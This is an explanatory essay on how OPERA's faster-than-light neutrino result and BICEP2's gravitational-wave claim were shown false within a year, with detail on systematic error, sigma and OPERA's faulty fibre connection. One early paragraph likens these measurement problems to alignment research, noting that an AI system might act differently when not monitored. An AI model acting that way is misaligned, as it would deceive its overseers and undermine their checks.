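# OPERA's faster-than-light neutrinos and BICEP2's gravitational waves: two false discoveries corrected within a year

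## Background: measurement errors, and when a discovery counts as corrected

The teams behind two physics experiments, OPERA in 2011 and BICEP2 in 2014, announced major discoveries that turned out to be false. Both teams gave up their claims in less than a year.

OPERA was a particle detector in the underground Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. It recorded neutrinos sent through 730 kilometres of the Earth's crust from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Neutrinos are nearly massless particles that pass through rock almost without interacting. On 23 September 2011 the team reported that these neutrinos arrived about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have, which Einstein's theory of relativity does not allow. The main cause was a badly connected optical fibre in the detector's timing system. According to the dated updates in CERN's *OPERA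 experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, its research director Sergio Bertolucci told a conference in Kyoto on 8 June 2012 that OPERA and three neighbouring experiments now found a speed consistent with that of light.

BICEP2 was a small telescope at the South Pole. It mapped the polarization of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe, which reaches Earth as faint microwaves from the whole sky. On 17 March 2014 its team announced an excess of B-modes, a swirling polarization pattern, and attributed it to gravitational waves from the first moments of the universe. Dust in our galaxy can produce the same pattern, and the BICEP2 team and the team of Planck, a European satellite, jointly concluded that the dust was bright enough to explain the signal. The European Space Agency released their analysis on 30 January 2015, one day after some Planck members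 had accidentally put a summary online, according to Scientific American's *Gravitational Waves Discovery Now Officially Dead*.

Nobody can watch a neutrino in flight or a gravitational wave crossing the early universe, so both teams had to infer their results from clocks, detectors and models. AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend and to check whether they do, has a similar difficulty. Researchers cannot directly observe whether a system represents a statement as true, or whether it would act differently if nobody were monitoring it. They must infer this from the system's outputs or from the numbers inside its network, using tools that, like clocks, can give misleading results.

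### Statistical and systematic error

Suppose a timekeeper at the end of a straight track starts a stopwatch on hearing the starting pistol, about 70 metres away. Sound takes about 0.2 seconds to travel that far, so the watch always starts 0.2 seconds late, and a runner who takes 10.0 seconds is timed at 9.8 seconds on average. The timekeeper's thumb is also unsteady, so individual readings scatter by about 0.3 seconds either way.

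The uncertainty that scatter adds to an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings, so after nine runs the timekeeper can report 9.8 seconds, give or take 0.1. The uncertainty falls to 0.03 seconds after 100 runs and 0.01 after 900. By then the average is still wrong by 0.2 seconds, twenty times its stated uncertainty, and more runs will shrink the stated uncertainty further without reducing the error.

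The scatter is a statistical error, an uncertainty that comes from limited data and shrinks as more data come in. The late start is a systematic error, a bias in the apparatus, calibration or model that more data of the same kind do not remove. In 1976 a group at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, saw a peak in its data that suggested a new particle, but the peak was a statistical fluctuation and disappeared when the group collected more data. The following year the same group found a real particle, the upsilon.

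Waiting does not reduce a systematic error. A second timekeeper doesn't help either if she stands next to the first and also starts her stopwatch when she hears the pistol. She has to watch for the smoke or stand at the starting line. An independent check here means a test that does not share the instrument, calibration or assumption under suspicion. In the autumn of 2011, the OPERA team repeated its measurement with pulses from CERN only three nanoseconds long, so that it could match each neutrino to a precise departure time. It detected about 20 neutrinos, which again appeared to arrive early. The repeat removed the doubt about departure times, but the suspect fibre still carried the clock signal. Strassler (2012), in *End of the OPERA Story*, notes that the faults the team later found affected both measurements.

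Experimenters try to estimate their systematic errors by assigning an uncertainty to each part of the apparatus and taking the square root of the sum of the squares. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011), the OPERA team's original paper, lists twelve uncertainties, which combine to 7.4 nanoseconds. The largest is 5.0 nanoseconds, for a beam monitor at CERN. Such an estimate can cover only the faults that somebody has thought of. The paper allows 1.0 nanosecond for the optical fibres at Gran Sasso, which is reasonable for a fibre in good order but far too small for one with a bad connection.

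The bias in BICEP2's result came from the team's model, which attributed too little of the B-mode excess to dust. The telescope worked and the excess was in its maps, which the joint analysis with Planck still used.

### Sigma, and why six of them can mislead

Sigma expresses the size of a result in units of its estimated standard error. OPERA measured neutrinos arriving 60.7 nanoseconds early, with a statistical error of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic error of 7.4. The combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 10.1 nanoseconds. The early arrival was six times that, so Adam and colleagues reported a significance of 6.0 sigma.

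Physicists also use sigma as shorthand for a probability. The p-value of a result is the chance of getting something at least as extreme if there is no new effect, and each p-value corresponds to a number of sigma on the bell curve. Three sigma corresponds to about 1 chance in 770, five sigma to about 1 in 3.5 million, and six sigma to about 1 in a billion. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) explains that particle physicists conventionally call a three-sigma result "evidence" and reserve "discovery" for five sigma. It also warns that a p-value is not the probability that the established theory is correct, a confusion it attributes particularly to journalists.

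Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, trace the argument for a five-sigma threshold to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld. New particles showed up at the time as bumps in histograms, and Rosenfeld estimated that the field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. A four-sigma fluke happens about once in 32,000 tries, so chance alone would produce several a year, but a five-sigma fluke only about once in 35 years. People were also poor judges of their own bumps. Grosso and colleagues retell a story from Luis Alvarez's Nobel lecture about a program that hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones. Its first user picked out two of the simulations as significant and dismissed everything else, including his own data.

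The high threshold therefore protects mainly against flukes, which become more likely when physicists look in very many places. This is called the look-elsewhere effect, and physicists can now often calculate it. When ATLAS, one of the teams that found the Higgs boson, allowed for all the masses at which a fluke might have appeared, the significance of its result fell from 5.9 sigma to 5.1. This was hardly a problem for OPERA's velocity measurement, which involved only one quantity, and chance was never a plausible explanation for the result.

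Sigma does not account for errors missing from the uncertainty estimate. A tiny p-value can rule out a fluctuation, but according to *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013), the question is then whether the effect is new physics or an uncontrolled systematic error. In *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, the particle physicist Lyons (2013) shows that if systematic errors dominate and the experimenters have underestimated them by a factor of two, a five-sigma result falls to 2.5 sigma and its p-value rises about 20,000-fold. He passes on his colleague Bob Cousins's recommendation to ask how much larger the systematic error would have to be to reduce a result above five sigma to five sigma, and whether an error of that size is plausible.

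If OPERA had estimated its systematic error at 10.0 nanoseconds instead of 7.4, its result would have fallen to about five sigma. Light travels about 80 centimetres in the extra 2.6 nanoseconds. An estimate of 19 nanoseconds would have brought the result down to three sigma.

One response is to require more sigma for less plausible claims. Lyons suggests three for effects that established theory already predicts, and more than eight for neutrinos faster than light. The odds on a hypothesis after an experiment equal the odds before it multiplied by how much better the hypothesis accounts for the data than its rival does, so an implausible claim needs stronger data. This reasoning is sound, but a higher threshold would not have excluded OPERA's false result for long. With unlimited data the statistical error would have fallen to zero, leaving only the systematic error of 7.4 ns. The measured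 60.7 ns would then have been an 8.2 sigma result, which exceeds Lyons's threshold.

More seriously, the sigma measures how far a result is from what would be expected with neither a real effect nor a hidden fault, so it can't distinguish between the two. If both would produce a 60-nanosecond shift, observing that shift doesn't change the odds between them. BICEP2 had the same problem. Ade, Aikin and colleagues (2014), in *Detection of B-Mode Polarization at Degree Angular Scales by BICEP2*, reported that the data disfavoured a universe without primordial gravitational waves at 7.0 sigma, but that figure made no allowance for dust. Their comparison of the signal at two frequencies disfavoured dust at only 1.7 sigma.

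### Correction time

Correction time is the time from the public announcement of a claim until the team that made it publicly accepts that it fails. By the dates above, this was 259 days for OPERA and 319 days for BICEP2.

Several events fall between those two points, and they can be far apart in time. Someone raises the first strong objection, someone finds the cause, the claimants accept it, and the field moves on to other work. The first objection to OPERA's result came with the announcement, when CERN pointed out in its press release that earlier tests of relativity made a violation unlikely. By Strassler's account, the team identified two problems in December 2011 and reported them publicly in February 2012. Neither had been confirmed by then, and the second, involving an oscillator, would have made the anomaly larger if it were real. On 16 March ICARUS, a neighbouring detector with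 its own timing, reported seven neutrinos travelling no faster than light. Strassler adds that OPERA quietly gave preliminary confirmation of the faults shortly before its two leaders stepped down, more than two months before the Kyoto conference. If that counts as acceptance, the correction took closer to six months than nine.

The stages can also come years apart. In 1906 the physicist Walter Kaufmann reported that his measurements on fast electrons contradicted special relativity. Within about a year Max Planck showed that the data did not decide the question and would even imply speeds greater than light's. According to the historian Gerald Holton, the experiment's shortcomings still took about a decade to become clear, and critics of relativity could keep citing it in the meantime. Sometimes the claimants never concede, and then the correction time has no end, even though everyone else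 has long since moved on.

A claim can fail without its opposite being established. OPERA's correction produced a neutrino speed that agreed with the speed of light, while BICEP2's produced only an upper limit on the tensor-to-scalar ratio, r, which gives the strength of primordial gravitational waves relative to the density variations of the early universe. The BICEP2 team had put r at 0.20. Ade, Aghanim and colleagues (2015), in *A Joint Analysis of BICEP2/Keck Array and Planck Data*, found that r was below 0.12 with 95% confidence, which leaves room for zero or a weaker signal. Science News' *Dust erases evidence for gravity wave detection* stressed that the waves may exist, and may even be hidden in BICEP2's data. The discovery claim still failed, because the evidence no longer supported it.

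### Honest error, pathological science and fraud

In a 1953 lecture, the American chemist Irving Langmuir coined the term "pathological science" for research in which honest investigators keep seeing an effect that does not exist. He described several recurring symptoms. The effect is barely detectable, and it hardly changes when the supposed cause grows stronger. The investigators claim great accuracy and answer each criticism with an excuse made up on the spot. Support rises to perhaps half the field, then fades. His examples included N-rays, a form of radiation that French physicists reported in 1903. Other writers later applied the label to polywater and cold fusion.

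Some of Langmuir's symptoms describe the signal, and others describe the people defending it. The latter matter more for telling a corrected error from a lingering one. OPERA's team claimed great accuracy, which is one of the symptoms, and was wrong. But it asked outsiders for independent measurements on the day of the announcement, and when the faults emerged it did not invent reasons why they couldn't matter. An error becomes pathological when its defenders invent such reasons to keep it alive after the grounds for it have gone, even if they are sincere.

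Fraud is different because the claimants know that the evidence is false. Around 2000, Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, published celebrated papers on organic semiconductors using data he had fabricated. Other laboratories failed to reproduce the results, but honest mistakes can also make replications fail. The decisive clue came when other physicists noticed identical noise in his graphs of supposedly different experiments.

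## How OPERA timed neutrinos and arrived at a speed above light

Neutrinos come in three types, electron, muon and tau, each named after its charged partner particle. A neutrino can change type as it travels, which is called oscillation. OPERA (Oscillation Project with Emulsion-tRacking Apparatus) was designed to detect such a change directly. CERN sent it a beam of almost pure muon neutrinos, and a team of about 180 physicists looked for tau particles, which would show that some of the neutrinos had become tau neutrinos on the way.

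The detector had two identical halves, each with a target of about 625 tonnes. Inside the targets, walls of lead and photographic film alternated with planes of plastic strips that give off light when a charged particle crosses them. The film recorded a particle's path in fine detail but not its timing, so the strips had to supply the time. Dario Autiero, a physicist from Lyon and OPERA's physics coordinator, realised that the team could use the same equipment to measure how fast the neutrinos travelled.

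Neutrinos have a tiny mass, so they must travel slightly slower than light, but at the energies of CERN's beam the difference is less than one part in ten billion billion. Any deviation from the speed of light large enough for OPERA to detect would have to come from new physics or a mistake.

Earlier measurements had not established any deviation from the speed of light, although one leaned in the same direction as OPERA's. In 2007 the team behind MINOS, a detector in Minnesota that received neutrinos from Fermilab over a similar distance, reported a neutrino speed 5.1 parts in 100,000 above that of light, with an uncertainty of 2.9. At that speed the neutrinos would have arrived about 125 nanoseconds earlier than light, give or take 70. This is a 1.8 sigma result, and chance alone produces one at least that large in that direction about once in 25 tries. The physicist Chad Orzel, in The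 MIT Press Reader's *The OPERA Experiment and the Value of High-Profile Scientific Blunders*, counts it as some support for OPERA. The support was weak, because the MINOS value was nearly as compatible with the speed of light as with OPERA's value.

The strictest test came from a supernova about 160,000 light years away. Its light and neutrinos both reached Earth in February 1987, so their speeds could not have differed by more than two parts in a billion. If those neutrinos had travelled as fast as OPERA's later appeared to, they would have arrived about four years before the light. But the supernova neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of CERN's, so the observation did not rule out an effect that grew steeply with energy.

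### The start, the finish and the distance

At CERN, the Super Proton Synchrotron accelerated protons, and a fast magnet ejected them towards a graphite target two metres long. The protons left in bursts lasting 10.5 microseconds (10,500 nanoseconds), two in every six-second cycle. Their collisions with the graphite produced short-lived particles called mesons, which decayed in a tunnel one kilometre long, giving off neutrinos.

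No instrument can register a neutrino as it leaves, so the team timed the protons instead. A beam current monitor, a ring-shaped transformer around the beam pipe, gave an electrical signal proportional to the number of protons passing through it at each moment. The monitor stood 743 metres before the target, and the neutrinos formed only when the mesons decayed, typically several hundred metres beyond the target. The gap between the monitor and the decay point hardly affected the timing, because the protons and mesons also travelled at very nearly the speed of light. The team simulated the beam and found that assuming the mesons moved at exactly that speed introduced an error of less than 0.02 nanoseconds.

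The clocks at the two ends also had to agree. The ordinary GPS receivers at CERN and Gran Sasso were accurate only to about 100 nanoseconds, too imprecise to detect the effect. In 2008 the team installed the same equipment at both sites, consisting of a GPS receiver of the kind that national laboratories use to compare atomic clocks and a caesium clock to keep it steady. The two receivers timed signals from the same satellites, so an error in a satellite's clock affected both readings equally and cancelled when the team subtracted one from the other. The Swiss metrology institute calibrated the two systems, and the resulting link between the sites was accurate to about 2 nanoseconds.

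Surveyors could place the target at CERN to within 2 centimetres. Gran Sasso was harder because GPS signals do not reach a laboratory under a mountain, so they set up GPS reference points at both ends of the 10-kilometre motorway tunnel that gives access to the laboratory and measured inwards from there with conventional surveying instruments. The distance from the beam monitor to OPERA's reference point was 731,278.0 metres, with an uncertainty of 20 centimetres that came mostly from the underground measurements. Light covers that distance in 2,439,281 nanoseconds. The GPS equipment was sensitive enough to register the L'Aquila earthquake of April 2009, which moved the site by about 7 centimetres.

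A 20-centimetre error in the distance changes the expected travel time by 0.7 nanoseconds. The distance would have had to be wrong by 18 metres to explain neutrinos arriving 60 nanoseconds early, so a fault in the clocks was always more likely.

### The timing chain

Because GPS works only on the surface, the team had to send the time down to the detector. Every millisecond, a receiver above ground sent a pulse of light through 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre to the detector's underground master clock. Between pulses, an oscillator in the master clock kept time. The master clock passed its signal to electronic cards beside the plastic strips. When a strip lit up, a counter on the card, which advanced every 10 nanoseconds, recorded the time of the flash.

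Every link in this chain takes time. A pulse that leaves the surface at noon reaches the master clock about 41 microseconds later. Unless the team allows for this, the underground clock runs 41 microseconds behind, and every neutrino appears to arrive too early. CERN had its own timing chain, from the central control room to the electronics that recorded the proton bursts. Adam and colleagues gave the main delays as follows.

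| Place | What causes the delay | Delay (ns) | Stated uncertainty (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Clock signal travelling from the control room to the beam electronics | 10,085 | 2 |
| CERN | Trigger that starts the recording of a burst | 30 | 1 |
| CERN | Beam monitor's signal travelling to the recorder | 580 | 5 |
| Gran Sasso | Clock signal travelling from the surface through the fibre and the master clock | 40,996 | 1 |
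| Gran Sasso | Master clock's signal travelling to the detector cards | 4,263 | 1 |
| Gran Sasso | Processing of the clock signal on the cards | 24.5 | 1 |
| Gran Sasso | Signal travelling from the light sensors to the time stamp | 50.2 | 2.3 |

The delays in the underground clock signal add up to about 45,300 nanoseconds, roughly 750 times the effect the team reported. The team also allowed an uncertainty of 3 nanoseconds for its simulation of how light spreads through the strips, and up to 2 nanoseconds for neutrinos that hit the rock in front of the detector and sent a muon (a heavier relative of the electron) into it.

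The team measured most of the long delays using a second fibre. If a signal takes time A to reach a distant point by its normal route and time B by the spare fibre, sending it both ways at once and comparing the arrival times gives A − B. Sending it out by the normal route and back by the fibre gives A + B. Half the sum of these results is A, so the team didn't need to know the length of the spare fibre. Physicists also measured the delays by carrying a caesium clock from one point to the other and comparing readings. The two methods agreed to within a nanosecond.

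The first calibration of the beam monitor left an uncertainty of 10 nanoseconds, by far the largest in the measurement. The team reduced it to 5 nanoseconds by comparing how the monitor and two faster detectors on the same beam line responded to twelve very short proton bunches on their way to the Large Hadron Collider.

### Matching thousands of neutrinos to the proton bursts

Even with good clocks and a known distance, OPERA could not precisely time a single neutrino, because any proton in a burst could have produced it and the burst lasted 10,500 nanoseconds, more than 170 times the early arrival OPERA reported. OPERA also detected very few neutrinos. From 2009 to 2011, about 100 billion billion protons were sent into the target, yielding some 16,000 usable events.

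The team compared two distributions instead. It took the beam monitor's record of every burst from which OPERA had caught a neutrino, added the records together, and scaled the total so that it gave the probability that a neutrino had set out at each moment within a burst. Call this curve w(t). For each event, the team then corrected the arrival time for all the delays and subtracted the time light would have needed for the journey. Call the results t₁, t₂ and so on, up to the last event, t_N. If neutrinos travel at the speed of light, these times should follow the curve w. If they all arrive early by the same amount, they should follow a copy of it that starts too soon, and adding the right correction δt to each time should bring the two back into line. The likelihood of a given correction is the product of the probabilities it assigns to all the events:

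L(δt) = w(t₁ + δt) × w(t₂ + δt) × … × w(t_N + δt)

In this method, called maximum likelihood, the best estimate of δt is the value that makes L largest. A narrower peak in L gives a smaller statistical error. The team did the fit separately for the two bursts in each cycle.

Sliding the events along a flat part of the curve doesn't change how well they fit. The timing information comes from the steep edges at the start and end of a burst, and from steps along the top that arise because the protons leave the accelerator that feeds the synchrotron over five turns. Comparing only the average times of the events and the protons would have given a statistical error of about 24 nanoseconds, and the full fit reduced this to 6.9.

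The fit also depended on rather few events. If a burst were perfectly flat, neutrinos arriving 60.7 nanoseconds early would put about 93 of the 16,111 events in the September analysis (about 0.6 per cent) before the earliest time they could have arrived at the speed of light, and the same number would be missing at the end. A small difference in shape between the proton burst and the neutrino burst could have shifted as many events, for instance if the target heated up during a burst and the later protons produced fewer neutrinos. Many of the critics' questions that autumn concerned this step.

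The team worked blind to avoid steering the analysis towards an expected answer. During the fit it used old, incomplete values from 2006 for the distance and the delays, so it did not know what the result implied. In the November analysis, the fit gave 1,043.4 nanoseconds. The up-to-date values accounted for 985.6 of these, leaving 57.8 unexplained. Blinding prevents physicists from stopping their search for errors as soon as the answer looks right, but it doesn't help if one of the delays has changed since the team last measured it.

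### Six months of checks, and one old number

The early arrival first appeared in a March 2011 analysis, and the team spent the next six months trying to explain it. They spent much of that time checking the timing link between the two sites. Physicists from the German metrology institute took a portable timing device to both CERN and Gran Sasso and found that the receivers differed by 2.3 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of 0.9. The team corrected for this difference. An engineer at CERN also rechecked the calibration.

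The team had also measured the 10,085-nanosecond delay at CERN three times in two years with a portable caesium clock. From July 2011 it left the two-fibre equipment running to see whether the delay drifted. The delay varied by no more than 0.4 nanoseconds as temperature changes affected the fibres and electronics. The team had already used a laser with pulses lasting a few trillionths of a second to measure how quickly the detector's strips and sensors responded. The spread of times within real events matched the simulation to within the 3 nanoseconds allowed.

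The fault that made the neutrinos look fast was in the connection between the 8.3-kilometre fibre and the master clock. The team measured the delay from the surface to the master clock with the two-fibre method in July 2006 and confirmed it with a portable caesium clock in June 2007. It did not measure the delay again until December 2011, after the data set was complete and it had announced its result twice. Adam and colleagues gave these dates in the revised paper they released in July 2012. In their preprint of September 2011 they had given the delay and its uncertainty of 1 nanosecond without a date, so outside readers could not tell that the measurement was four years old.

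Two unrelated methods had given the same value for the fibre delay, one in 2006 and the other in 2007. Their agreement showed that the value was right in those years, but not that it was still right later. It understandably seemed safe, since a fibre in a tunnel has no obvious reason to change length. For the delay at CERN, the team had evidence both that the methods were sound and that the value was still current.

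### The September announcement

Autiero presented the result in a seminar at CERN on 23 September 2011. The neutrinos had arrived 60.7 nanoseconds early, so they appeared to travel faster than light by 2.48 parts in 100,000.

The team had also tested whether the effect depended on energy, using the 5,489 events for which the detector could measure it. Neutrinos below 20 GeV (a GeV is a billion electronvolts) arrived 53.1 nanoseconds early and those above arrived 67.1 early, with statistical errors of about 18 on each. Adam and colleagues concluded that the data showed no sign of energy dependence. This made it harder to reconcile OPERA with the supernova, which required an effect that almost vanished at low energies. The neutrinos in the upper group had about three times the average energy of those in the lower one, so an effect proportional to energy should have been about three times as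 large for them. The errors were too large to exclude this, but the two values looked more like a constant shift, which a wrongly set clock would also produce.

In the closing lines of the preprint, the team said that it would keep looking for unknown systematic effects, and added: "We deliberately do not attempt any theoretical or phenomenological interpretation of the results." Antonio Ereditato, OPERA's spokesperson, told the seminar that the team believed its measurement was sound, and invited other physicists to find the mistake or repeat the experiment. The MIT Press Reader also quotes him as saying that "a result is never a discovery until other people confirm it". The team was cautious about what the result meant but more confident in its reliability, reporting a significance of 6.0 sigma.

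The restraint did not last long outside the laboratory. The Italian education minister, Mariastella Gelmini, congratulated the experiment in a press release and praised her government for helping to pay for a tunnel between CERN and Gran Sasso. No such tunnel exists, and Italians joked about it for months.

Some of OPERA's own physicists thought the announcement was premature. Fifteen members of the collaboration kept their names off the September preprint, according to Gizmodo. Caren Hagner, who led the Hamburg group, did not sign and told Physics World that the team should do more checks before submitting the paper to a journal. Many of her colleagues were convinced that any mistake found would not be OPERA's, but she was not. "There are so many things that people outside can't check," she said. Laura Patrizii, who led the Bologna group and did sign, said that the dissenters did not suspect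 anyone of hiding a mistake but were concerned about the size of the claim, since a particle faster than light would "kill modern physics as we know it".

Hagner's point was that outsiders could study the fit, the geometry and the treatment of relativity, as many did within weeks, but could not go into the cavern and measure a fibre. John Learned, a neutrino physicist at the University of Hawaii, made the same guess, saying that any blunder was probably "in the details not accessible to outsiders".

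### The short-pulse test and the November revision

To address the criticism of the fit, CERN supplied 3-nanosecond pulses for OPERA's repeat measurement, which ran from 22 October to 6 November 2011. Each cycle delivered four pulses, 524 nanoseconds apart, so the team could tell which pulse had produced a neutrino even if it arrived some 60 nanoseconds early, and didn't need to fit a curve.

This method required a beam about 60 times weaker than usual. OPERA recorded 35 events in the two weeks, and the 20 that passed the selection arrived 62.1 nanoseconds early on average. Individual arrival times scattered by about 16 nanoseconds, mostly because the master clock could register the incoming GPS pulse only to within 25 nanoseconds either way. Dividing the scatter by the square root of 20 gives a statistical error of 3.7 nanoseconds. Because their departure times were known, these 20 neutrinos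 gave a more precise result than the 15,000 whose individual departure times were unknown.

The test ruled out the heating of the target, the timing of the magnets that focused the mesons, the beam monitor's response to long bursts and the statistics of the fit as explanations for the early arrival. But the protons still passed the same monitor, and the clock signal still took the same route. In an update to its press release, CERN wrote that the test "confirms the accuracy of OPERA's timing measurement", but the test had confirmed only the departure times. CERN was right to add that the anomaly still needed an independent measurement.

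Press coverage was less careful about the difference. The headline of Johnston (2011), *New tests support superluminal-neutrino claim*, was typical. The test supported the claim against one group of objections, but a reader could easily think a second experiment had found the same thing.

On 17 November the team submitted a revised paper to the *Journal of High Energy Physics*. The team had reanalysed the original data, this time allowing for the Earth's rotation during the neutrinos' flight, which adds 2.2 nanoseconds to the time light would need. It had also discarded about 5 per cent of the events, in which the first flash stood apart from the rest and might have been electronic noise that made the neutrino look early. In the remaining 15,223 events, the neutrinos arrived 57.8 nanoseconds early. A second method, which matched each neutrino to its own burst rather than to the combined curve,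 gave 54.5 nanoseconds.

The new significance was 6.2 sigma, slightly higher than before, even though the measured early arrival had shrunk and its statistical error had grown from 6.9 to 7.8 nanoseconds. The significance rose because the team now stated the systematic error, previously 7.4 nanoseconds either way, separately for each direction. The early arrival might be too small by 8.3 nanoseconds or too large by 5.9, and only the second error would bring the neutrinos' speed closer to that of light. The increase came from a better account of the known uncertainties, and none of the changes addressed the undiscovered error in the clock signal.

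Reports of who signed the November paper conflict. *Neutrino Finding Is Repeated in Second Experiment, Opera Scientists Say*, in The New York Times, reported that Ereditato said "They all signed" when asked about the members who had refused in September. Gizmodo counted 174 authors on the September preprint and 179 on the November one, an increase that is hard to reconcile with Autiero's statement that most of the fifteen who had refused had since agreed to sign. Gizmodo also cited a report in *Science*, in which a source inside the collaboration said that about four of the fifteen had signed the journal submission and that four other members had now declined.

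## How the OPERA error was found: a fibre connection, cosmic rays and neighbouring detectors

Theorists could test OPERA's result by working out what else would have to be true if neutrinos travelled faster than light. A week after the September seminar, Cohen and Glashow (2011) argued in *New Constraints on Neutrino Velocities* that such neutrinos would have lost most of their energy on the way to Gran Sasso, and that the neutrinos OPERA detected had not.

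### Neutrinos that should have lost their energy

A charged particle that moves through water faster than light does in water gives off a glow, called Cherenkov radiation, and loses energy. Neutrinos have no charge, but the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay, acts on them. Cohen and Glashow calculated that a neutrino moving faster than light in empty space would radiate through the weak force, mainly by emitting an electron and its antiparticle, a positron. An ordinary neutrino can't do this because energy and momentum would not both be conserved, but a neutrino at the speed OPERA reported could. At 17.5 GeV, the average energy of the beam, it would behave as if it had a mass equivalent to 0.12 GeV, about 120 times the mass of the electron and positron together.

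Each emission would carry off about three quarters of the neutrino's energy. The rate of loss also grows with the sixth power of the energy, so a neutrino with twice the energy loses it 64 times as fast. Neutrinos that start with very different energies therefore end up with nearly the same one. If a neutrino sets out with energy E₀, Cohen and Glashow's formula for the energy E it has left on arrival is

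1/E⁵ = 1/E₀⁵ + 1/E_T⁵

E_T depends only on the neutrino's speed and the distance it travels, and for OPERA it is 12.5 GeV. A neutrino that left CERN with 40 GeV would arrive with 12.5 GeV, and one that left with 17.5 GeV would arrive with 12.1 GeV. Hardly any should arrive with more than 12.5 GeV, yet the neutrinos in the higher of OPERA's two energy groups averaged about 43 GeV.

Neutrinos from other sources gave tighter limits on any speed above that of light. Super-Kamiokande, an underground detector in Japan, had recorded neutrinos of 1,000 GeV that had crossed about 10,000 kilometres of the Earth. IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice, had recorded some above 100,000 GeV. If the excess speed were about the same at all these energies, neutrinos could exceed the speed of light by at most about one part in 100 billion. The excess OPERA reported was more than a million times larger than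 that limit.

ICARUS, a detector in the neighbouring hall at Gran Sasso, could test Cohen and Glashow's prediction in OPERA's own beam. It held 760 tonnes of liquid argon, in which charged particles leave finely detailed tracks. Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2011), in *A search for the analogue to Cherenkov radiation by high energy neutrinos*, compared its neutrinos with the prediction. Cohen was a co-author. The team corrected a small numerical factor in the original formula and dropped its assumption that neutrinos lose energy smoothly. A 19 GeV neutrino would travel about 490 kilometres on average before emitting a pair, so some would make the whole trip without emitting any. The team therefore simulated each neutrino's journey.

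| Events in ICARUS | Observed | Expected with no energy loss | Expected at OPERA's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrino interactions that produced a muon | 308 | 315 | 98 |
| Those that left more than 25 GeV in the detector | 25 | 18 | practically none |
| Electron–positron pairs along the beam direction | 0 | 0 | 7.4 million |

The missing pairs are the strongest part of this evidence. About two trillion neutrinos passed through ICARUS during the period, and at OPERA's speed they should have left millions of pairs in the detector. From the absence of these pairs, Antonello and colleagues calculated that neutrinos could exceed the speed of light by at most about one part in 80 million, roughly 2,000 times less than OPERA had reported. The calculation used neither a clock nor the distance from CERN, so a fault in OPERA's timing could not have affected it, but it did depend on the theory that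 predicted the pairs.

### What the theoretical arguments could settle

Giudice, Sibiryakov and Strumia (2011), in *Interpreting OPERA results on superluminal neutrino*, tried to construct a theory that allowed for OPERA's faster-than-light neutrinos without contradicting earlier tests of relativity, and found that it would have to satisfy several awkward conditions.

For OPERA's result to be right, all three types of neutrino would need almost exactly the same excess speed. Neutrino oscillation depends on the types staying in step as they travel, and physicists had observed it following the expected pattern. From this, Giudice and colleagues calculated that the excess speeds could differ by no more than about one part in 10 billion billion.

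To fit the supernova of 1987 as well, the excess speed had to grow faster than the square of the energy. In that case, OPERA's higher-energy neutrinos should have been early by at least nine times as much as the lower-energy group, but they were not. Giudice and colleagues could fit all the data only by assuming that the excess speed rose steeply up to about 10 GeV, where OPERA's measurements began, and then levelled off.

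They could build models that behaved like this by adding new kinds of neutrino, but all the models conflicted with measurements of electrons. In quantum theory, an electron can briefly turn into a neutrino and a W boson, one of the particles that carry the weak force. If neutrinos travel faster than light, this process makes electrons do so too, by a smaller amount. Giudice and colleagues estimated that electrons would exceed the speed of light by at least one part in a billion. Measurements at LEP, an earlier collider at CERN, had already limited any excess to about five parts in a million billion, some 200,000 times less.

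They concluded that OPERA's result was "not necessarily inconsistent" with other tests on neutrinos but needed very particular assumptions, and that the limits on electrons were a formidable obstacle. In a note added later, they described Cohen and Glashow's argument as just as strong as their own and more direct. They also argued that it was hard to avoid, since any neutrino faster than light would have some way to decay.

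*Pair Production Constraints on Superluminal Neutrinos Revisited* (2011) described a model that avoids Cohen and Glashow's argument. In it, the neutrino's energy and momentum stay in the same proportion as those of light, so it has no surplus energy with which to make a pair. *Challenges Confronting Superluminal Neutrino Models* (2011) argued more generally that theory can rule out models that share its assumptions, but that an experiment can be disproved only when another group fails to repeat it. Nearly all the models proposed by then shared Cohen and Glashow's assumptions closely enough to be ruled out, and the few exceptions probably survived because their inventors had not yet worked out the details.

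This is logically right, but it understates how much the arguments should have changed a physicist's opinion. To believe OPERA in late 2011, one had to suppose that the neutrinos' speed changed with energy in an odd way, that they did not radiate, and that something cancelled the effect on electrons. It was far more likely that one of a dozen delays was wrong, and most physicists thought so.

Theoretical arguments could not show which delay was wrong, because an error of 60 nanoseconds in the GPS link, the beam monitor or the underground clock would have produced the same anomaly. Giudice and colleagues suggested an experiment that might have narrowed the search. T2K, a Japanese project, sends neutrinos 295 kilometres. If neutrinos travelled faster than light by OPERA's margin, they would reach T2K's detector about 24 nanoseconds early, because the gain grows with distance, whereas a fixed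 clock error would be the same at any distance.

### The fibre connection

CERN's neutrino beam shut down for the winter at the end of 2011, and OPERA's physicists used the pause to check whether their timing system had stayed stable. In early December they remeasured the delay between the GPS receiver on the surface and the output of the underground master clock, using the same two-fibre method as in 2006. Adam and colleagues published the readings in their revised paper.

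| When the team measured | Delay (ns) | Scatter of individual readings (ns) |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 40,995.5 | 3.2 |
| December 2011, as the team found the fibre | 41,068.6 | 6.0 |
| After the team reconnected the fibre | 40,994.1 | 3.2 |

The delay had grown by 73 nanoseconds, and the individual readings scattered almost twice as widely. By mid-February 2012, the team had traced both changes to a fibre that was not properly plugged in at the master clock. When technicians restored the connection, both the delay and the scatter returned to their 2006 values.

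The delay arose after the light had left the fibre, since a bad connection does not slow light down and the length of the fibre had not changed. In the master clock, a converter turned each flash of light into an electrical pulse, an amplifier enlarged the pulse, and a circuit called a comparator registered it when its voltage rose past a set threshold. The badly seated connector let less light through, so the amplifier's output rose more slowly, levelled off lower and took longer to reach the threshold. A pulse that rises half as fast, for example, takes twice as long to cross the same threshold.

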